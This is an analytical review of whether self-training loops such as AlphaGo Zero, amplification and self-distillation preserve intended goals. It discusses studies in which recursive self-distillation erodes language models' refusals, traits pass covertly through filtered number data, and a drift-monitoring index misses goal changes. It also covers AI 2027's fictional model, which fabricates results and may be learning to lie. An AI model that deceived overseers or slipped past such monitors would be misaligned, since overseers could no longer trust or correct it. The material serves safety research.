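But imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky points out that it is easier to build a program that beats the historical Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. A less exact copy may lose the guarantee, and how quickly depends on how it differs from the original. A copy exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe, but one that merely passed a human inspection could have any hidden property the inspector would miss.

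Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He proposed using a smarter overseer with insight into the weaker system's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations where a system is most likely to behave badly. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

Go makes imperfect copying look less serious than it is. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman even though its raw network stayed far weaker than the full program. Many copying mistakes lost games, so the next round of games could expose them. No equivalent test would expose a copy that played just as well but had slightly different goals.

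### A bound on accumulated error

Reinforcement learning theory offers a way to examine the value of grounding more precisely. Approximate policy iteration is a simplified relative of expert iteration. In each round, the learner estimates how well its current policy will do from every position, then changes the policy to favor the moves that look best according to those estimates. A standard result limits how far the policy can remain from the best one:

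limsup ‖V* − V^(π_k)‖∞ ≤ (δ + 2γε) / (1 − γ)²

The symbols have these meanings:

- π_k is the policy after k rounds, and V^(π_k) gives the total reward it can expect from each position.
- V* gives the total reward that the best possible policy can expect from each position.
- ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference at any position, and limsup is the highest level that this difference keeps returning to, or approaching, as k grows.
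- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much.
- ε is the largest error, at any position and in any round, in the estimate of V^(π_k).
- δ is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice falls short of the best-looking choice, again at any position and in any round.

In a loop like AlphaGo Zero's, the value network's mistakes would contribute to ε. Imperfect search and imperfect imitation would contribute to δ.

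*Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) proves a close variant in which the learner always takes the best-looking move, so δ = 0. The same reasoning explains the squared denominator. If the gap before a round is L, the gap after it is at most γL + b, where b = (δ + 2γε)/(1 − γ). Because each round shrinks earlier additions by a factor of γ, the additions over many rounds total at most b + γb + γ²b + …, which equals b/(1 − γ).

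The old shortfall shrinks because every round is grounded in the same reward function. The learner evaluates its new policy by the rewards that policy will earn, not by whether it resembles the previous one.

The bound is a weak guarantee in practice. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, it allows a gap of 1.8. If results run from −1 to 1, no gap can exceed 2, so estimates that are wrong by 0.01 make the bound nearly useless. Go programs usually don't discount, so γ = 1 and the denominator is zero. *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) notes that bounds of this type go to infinity as γ approaches 1. It derives a finite bound for average reward, but assumes that any state can eventually lead to any other under every policy, which isn't true of a game that ends. The standard bound also applies to a single learner in a fixed environment, but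 in self-play the opponent changes whenever the policy does.

Positions that self-play never visits are a more serious problem, because ε and δ are maximums over all positions, while training reduces the average error on positions the program reaches. A network could have an average error of 0.001 on those positions and still rate a lost position elsewhere as a certain win. Then ε is 2, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

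Researchers have therefore developed versions that use averages. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures δ as an average shortfall over a chosen distribution of states, ν, and lets the improvement step look several moves ahead, as MCTS does. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) distinguishes ν, the distribution on which the learner keeps its errors small, from μ, the distribution later used to judge the policy.

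A guarantee about ν becomes weaker when it is extended to positions drawn from another distribution, μ, which an adversary would get to choose. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives bounds that include an extra factor, [C(ν)]^(1/p). Roughly, C(ν) measures how thinly ν covers the positions that play could lead to, and p specifies how the errors are averaged. If one of those positions makes up one in a million of the training examples, C(ν) can be a million, which makes the bound a thousand times looser when p = 2. If the position never occurs in training, C(ν) is infinite and there is no guarantee.

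The bound also assumes a fixed objective. V* is defined only for a given reward function, and the calculation uses the same function in every round. The bound therefore limits how badly a learner can do by a constant measure. It does not establish whether a goal would survive in a loop where each system took its standard of success from the previous one.

### A simple model of drift

A toy model can illustrate that other case. It is not a measurement of any real system, and its numbers are chosen for convenience. Let d_k be the distance, along a single dimension, between a system's goal after k rounds and the goal its designers intended. Each round corrects a share c of the existing deviation and then adds a random error e_k, independent of earlier errors, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

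d_(k+1) = (1 − c) · d_k + e_k

If nothing corrects the deviation, c = 0 and the errors accumulate as a random walk. Their variances add, so the standard deviation after 20 rounds is √20, or about 4.5. If each round corrects half the deviation, the standard deviation levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.25), or about 1.15.

| Share corrected in each round | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
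| None | 1.00 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 10.00 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Even a weak correction makes a large difference over many rounds, which supports AlexMennen's view that distillation doesn't have to be perfect. But assuming random errors is optimistic, because they partly cancel out. If every round pushes the goal one unit in the same direction, the uncorrected system is 20 units from its original goal after 20 rounds, while the half-corrected one settles 2 units from it.

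The model also assumes that the correction moves goals toward the right target. If the checker's standard is 3 units from what the designers want, a half-corrected system will hover around 3 units away, however many rounds it goes through. A check also corrects only what it can detect. If goals vary along two dimensions and the check measures only one, the standard deviation after 20 rounds is 1.15 along that dimension and still 4.5 along the other. In Go, the unmeasured dimension would be any difference in aims that affects only positions outside training.

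Christiano hopes the system could correct itself, because a policy close enough to being aligned would use its extra thinking to become more aligned. In the model, c would then be above zero near the target and zero further away. Suppose the system corrects half its deviation as long as it stays within 3 units, and the errors follow a normal distribution. It then has slightly under a 1% chance of leaving that range in a typical round, or roughly 15% over 20 rounds and more than half over 100. Once outside, it no longer corrects its deviation. Smaller errors or a wider range would make the chance of leaving much lower, but nobody has measured either quantity for an AI system's goals.

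### The analogy in AI 2027

Forecasts of rapid AI progress have also used AlphaGo's training as a model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI. Iterated distillation and amplification is one of two breakthroughs behind its model Agent-3 in March 2027. *AI 2027* cites AlphaGo as the precedent, with tree search and self-play as the amplification and reinforcement learning as the distillation.

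OpenBrain amplifies Agent-3 by having it think for longer, use tools and consult other AIs. The company keeps the best results and trains the model to reach them more directly. The model becomes a superhuman programmer, and 200,000 copies of it help make the company's algorithmic progress four times as fast.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that early versions of the method worked on mathematics and programming because those tasks often have a clear right answer. In their story, the loop spreads to other work once models become good at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of research. A learned judge then serves the purpose that the rules serve in Go, and any error in its standards becomes part of the training target.

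AI 2027 does not adopt Christiano's hope that amplification would preserve alignment. In its scenario, OpenBrain's safety team has to work on Agent-3's goals separately, and it only partly succeeds. The model ends up trying to do what looks good to the company, which isn't always what is good. During honesty training, it fabricates results less and less often, but the team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

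## Training loops outside games, with and without a fixed checker

Outside games, mathematics is probably the closest thing to Go. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check one written in a formal language without judging whether it looks convincing. Most other work has no such checker, and researchers who train language models on the models' own output often have to manage without one.

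### Proofs that a computer can check

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If proving a theorem is treated as a game, a position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a line of the proof. Lean rejects any line that doesn't follow and reports when nothing is left to prove, much as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. AlphaProof can therefore learn from every proof Lean accepts.

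The program needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, a system based on Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, roughly 80 versions of each.

AlphaProof also trains while it is solving the hardest problems. Particle News' *Nature publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's verifiable math AI behind IMO silver-level score* explains that the system generates many variants of the problem and learns from those. This is practical because Lean can check its proofs of the variants too, so nobody has to supply the answers.

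At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest. A companion system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score matched that of a silver medallist. Google DeepMind (2024) described this as a first for AI. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

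Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If a translator uses natural numbers where the problem meant integers, a false claim can become provable, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Such mismatches may be common, since the translation system succeeds on the first attempt only 60% of the time, according to DAIR.AI's summary. They do limited harm in training, where a valid proof of an unintended statement is still useful practice, but they matter much more to someone who wants to know whether their own conjecture is true.

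AlphaProof is good evidence that expert iteration also works outside board games. It is about as informative as AlphaGo Zero on keeping a goal fixed, because in both systems the standard of success is outside the network and applies to every attempt.

### Lessons from a board-game search

A training loop can also use a checker to verify only the training material, not the model's answers. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used board games in this way to teach language models to reason.

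The researchers first trained a separate MuZero-family search program for each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Each program then played itself, running 50 simulations per move, and recorded its preferred move, the alternatives, possible replies and its value estimates. The researchers replayed these records under the rules of the game and discarded any they couldn't reproduce. They turned the rest into written exercises, up to 5,000 per game. In four fifths of the exercises, the task was to give the best move. The others were simple questions about the board, such as how many legal moves there were.

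In the most successful training method, the language model first writes its own solution. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the search program's record, then predicts each next word of that solution. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. At test time the model has no access to the search.

As a control, Molfetta and colleagues ran the same procedure with exercises from a simple program that followed fixed rules without search. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. Qwen and Llama are families of openly available language models.

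| Model | Before training | After rule-following exercises | After search exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 12.5 points from training only on board games, but 9.8 of those points came from exercises that did not use search. Some of those 9.8 points may come from learning to format answers as required, since a base model has not been trained to follow instructions. The other models gained little or nothing.

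The search made a larger difference in games the model had not seen. The smallest model won 15% of these before training, 35% after the rule-following exercises and 45% after the search exercises. Its average score after the search exercises, with draws counted as half, was 39.9%. That score can't be lower than the win rate if both cover the same games in the same way, so I would treat the exact figures with caution.

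Replaying a record confirms that its moves are legal and lead to the recorded positions, but not that the preferred move is the best one, which still depends on the search program's estimates. The language model learns from the search program but never guides a later search, so the experiment tests distillation without the repeated rounds in which errors could build up.

### Answers built from the model's own answers

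Christiano and colleagues tested a loop in which nobody scores the final answers. It uses question-splitting amplification, in which a person combines the model's answers to smaller questions and the model learns from the combined answer.

Their 2018 experiments used a hand-coded program in place of the person. A second network learned to imitate that program, so that the loop didn't have to call it every time. There were five tasks:

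- Apply a rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times and report where one item ends up.
- Find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables.
- Add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*.
- Find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links.
- Find the label that belongs to a point's group in a set of separate branching networks.

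In the rearrangement task, let σ(x) be the place where item x goes. Suppose σ(1) = 3, σ(3) = 5, σ(5) = 2 and σ(2) = 4. To find where item 1 is after four steps, the program splits the question into two two-step questions. It queries the model for two steps from 1, which should give 5, then for two steps from 5, which should give 4. Early in training, the model's answers to these subquestions are random, so the combined answer is usually wrong. But the program can answer any two-step question without the model by looking up two single steps. The model learns those answers first, then the four-step answers that depend on them, and so on.

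For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers. The loop learned almost as quickly, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop called the hand-coded program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. The questions became harder whenever the model could predict at least 85% of the answers the loop itself had produced, so even this step didn't depend on knowing the correct answers.

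The loop could correct the model's errors because the program split questions in a mathematically valid way, and the simplest questions, such as "what is σ(5)?", always received a correct answer from the data instead of from the model. If the model learns a wrong answer for two steps from 5, the loop will produce the right one when it next trains on that question, as long as the second network has learned to imitate the program properly.

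Corrections therefore spread from the simplest questions to harder ones, much as knowledge of the winner spreads backwards from the end of a game. Errors spread the same way, so if the model answers two-step questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, combining two answers gives the right four-step result about 90% of the time.

I think this makes the experiment closer to AlphaGo Zero than its lack of a reward function suggests. Fixed code applied a correct standard in every round, but only to the parts of an answer, not the whole. The result is still important because it shows that a training loop can use a correct standard even when no one can check its final answers.

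It's much less clear what would do this job for the questions Christiano and colleagues care about, such as which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. Someone has to decide how much a shorter wait for commuters is worth if it means closing a stop that elderly residents use, and the answer can't be looked up in a table. They hoped the model would learn such value judgments from the person along with its skills. None of the five tasks included any, and they say their experiments don't show whether people can break up realistic questions.

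### Refusals that wore away

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a loop in which nothing checks any part of the answers. In self-distillation, one language model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra piece of text, called a cue, and the student learns to answer as the teacher does, but without seeing the cue. For instance, if the cue "check your arithmetic" makes a model more careful, self-distillation can make it more careful without the cue. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step.

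When the teacher writes the answers, the loss is

L = E_y Σ_t D_KL( π(·|x, f, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, y_<t) )

Here x is the request, f is the cue, y is an answer written by the teacher, and y_<t is the part of y before word t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Diplodocus's training used to penalize departures from human play, measures how far the student's prediction of each word is from the teacher's. In another version, the student writes the answers and the two policies swap places in the divergence.

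The main experiments used two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The training set was 20 harmful requests, such as asking how to break into someone's account. Both models initially refused these or gave answers that the researchers considered safe, though a few of Phi-4's answers were borderline. For example, when asked about improvised weapons, it suggested household objects for self-defence.

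The cues were "Excellent", "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request". Neither of the first two cues made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers then measured how often the trained models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test, none of which had appeared in training.

When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. Each update used one request and one answer, and the updated model immediately became the new teacher, so each update counts as a round. Qwen3 took 120 rounds to reach 97%, or six passes through the 20 requests, and Phi-4 took 80 rounds to reach 94%. When the students wrote the answers, training took many more rounds and compliance reached only 47–57%. With "I like Owls" as the cue, compliance rose to as high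 as 89% for Phi-4.

The recursion was probably responsible, because compliance didn't rise in two further controls. In one, the teacher stayed frozen as the original model. In the other, the researchers simply trained the models on the original teacher's safe answers. The control cue, which tells the model not to help, didn't raise compliance either.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few words, and that each round builds on the shift from the last. They found that the trained models differed from the originals mostly in those opening words. As a made-up example, suppose the odds of a compliant opening are 1 in 1,000, the cue raises them by 5%, and the student copies the teacher perfectly. With a frozen teacher, the odds never go above 1.05 in 1,000. If each student becomes the next teacher, the odds grow by 5% every round.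 After 120 rounds they are about 350 times higher, and about a quarter of answers have a compliant opening. This is the same problem as letting Diplodocus's reference policy move.

The researchers also varied the training requests. In the next table, the teacher writes the answers and the cue is always "Excellent". They looked for the riskiest harmless requests by using the model's gradients to estimate which updates would most favor compliant answers over refusals. They also tried the 20 requests that this method rated least risky.

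| Training requests | Qwen3 compliance | Phi-4 compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 99% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Harmless only, chosen as riskiest | 83% | 70% |
| Harmless only, chosen as least risky | 28% | 55% |

The last figure for Phi-4 is puzzling. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that randomly generated harmless requests didn't cause misalignment in early trials, yet the supposedly least risky requests doubled Phi-4's compliance. Either the selection method doesn't work well for that model or the early trials missed something.

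A more realistic experiment replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, who had instructions to accept refusals. When the student wrote the answers, the user praised them, and Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. When the teacher wrote the answers, the user only said beforehand what style of explanation it preferred, and compliance reached as much as 64%. Across six Qwen3 models, the change in compliance ranged with size from a slight fall in the smallest to a rise of 64 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model. This may be because larger models respond more strongly to a cue.

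For some of the figures, the researchers reported each setting at the stage of training when misalignment was highest on a separate set of questions, after excluding models that produced too much gibberish. These figures therefore show how bad the effect can get, and a developer who stopped at another point might see less of it. If training continues for long enough, the models break down and do things like repeat the cue.

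A model can also comply with a request without giving a harmful answer. A second test, StrongREJECT, scores how harmful the answers are. After Qwen3 trained on the riskiest harmless requests, it complied with 83% of SORRY-Bench's requests, but its StrongREJECT score rose only from 11% to 24%. Both measures rose sharply when the training requests were harmful.

The experiments don't show whether the models' goals changed. Refusing can be a shallow habit that depends largely on how an answer begins, and a model could lose that habit without acquiring a new aim. The experiments do show that a behavior the designers wanted can disappear within about a hundred rounds when nothing in the loop maintains it. The affected models did as well as before on tests of school mathematics and of following instructions, so a developer who checked only those skills would have missed the loss.

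The study covers two model families and none of the largest models, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

### An index of drift

If drift can go unnoticed, an obvious response is to measure it in every round. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a "Goal Drift Index" for this purpose. It compares a model's current answer with its first one:

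GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.12 · lexical + 0.21 · structural + 0.29 · distributional

The semantic part measures the distance between numerical representations of the two answers' meanings, and the lexical part compares their vocabulary. The structural part compares layout, such as length and number of lines. The distributional part compares recent answers as a group with the early ones. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgments of which answers had drifted.

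They tested the index on Qwen3-8B with 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. The model revised each answer for up to 20 cycles. Scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index for each subject stayed between 0.32 and 0.36, below the alarm threshold of 0.44.

I don't think the index measures goals. Suppose a model replaces a wrong solution with a correct one whose layout differs in every respect, so that the structural part is at its maximum of 1. If the semantic, lexical and distributional parts are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.15, the index is 0.33, about the average that Sahoo and colleagues report for mathematics, yet the model has only got better at the task and its aim hasn't changed. In a long answer about wild mushrooms, deleting "not" from "these are not safe to eat" could kill someone but would barely move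 the index.

The index could still be useful as a general alarm, since a large change in a model's answers is often worth checking. But the experiment shows little about how well it works even for this purpose. A run stopped if the index passed the threshold, so low values are partly a result of the design. Sahoo and colleagues assume that an unmonitored model would drift more, but they didn't run one for comparison. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The second matches their count of 173 out of 189.

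The loop also differs from the others in that each cycle seems to have given the model a new prompt without changing its weights, so there was probably no distillation. Another difference is that the loop had a checker for the quality of its answers, since the feedback in those prompts drew on scores computed from reference solutions. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the index measures distance from a bad starting point if the original model is already misaligned.

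### Traits that pass through numbers

Checking the training data for anything suspicious may not be enough either. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favorite animal.

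This happens most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although later work has found transfer between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it produces. A student with the same internal layout can match these numbers by learning a similar push, and it then acquires the liking for cats too.

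Nief and colleagues confirmed the effect but found it fragile. They used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

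It also depended on the text placed before the conversation. The 50% figure comes from tests that opened with the same standard introduction as the training examples. Without that introduction, the figure was 13%.

This partly conflicts with the findings of Cloud and colleagues, who got strong and consistent results from OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether those results depend on the same settings. The same explanation can't account for progressive misalignment, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all of their models' weights.

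The student doesn't always copy the teacher's trait exactly. Nief and colleagues noticed that models trained to love wolves often named the wolverine. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. It is also unclear whether the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always liked their subject, so a student that talks about owls may have learned to like them or may just have become more likely to mention them. A teacher that hated owls would help to separate the two.

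The main question for a training loop is what happens over many rounds, but Cloud and colleagues tested only one, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes. Their result still means that filtering each round's data for bad content wouldn't guarantee a clean student. It differs from progressive misalignment, in which the first teacher's answers were safe and the unsafe behavior appeared only in later rounds.

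### Why neither kind of loop tests the other

AlphaGo Zero and progressive misalignment differ in much more than whether the loop had a fixed rule, so we can't attribute the first loop staying on course and the second going astray to the rule alone.

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so it had no aims or good habits to lose. The language models had learned a habit of refusing in earlier training, and the question was whether it would last. AlphaGo Zero's search also produced better moves than the raw network. Adding "Excellent" to a request doesn't produce better answers by any measure, so the language models' loop had distillation but no real amplification. The loss of refusals is therefore weak evidence about Christiano's proposal, in which an overseer would improve the answers in each round. AlphaGo Zero's steady progress at winning, in turn, is no evidence that habits its scoring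 rule never measured would survive training.

A closer comparison would take a language model that refuses harmful requests, train it in a loop to write Lean proofs, and test after every round whether it still refuses. The loop itself would use Lean to check the proofs but would have no check on the refusals. If the proofs got better while the model refused harmful requests less often, that would be direct evidence that a fixed checker protects only what it checks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly ask whether a model's safety would erode if developers chose coding tasks that made it a better programmer.
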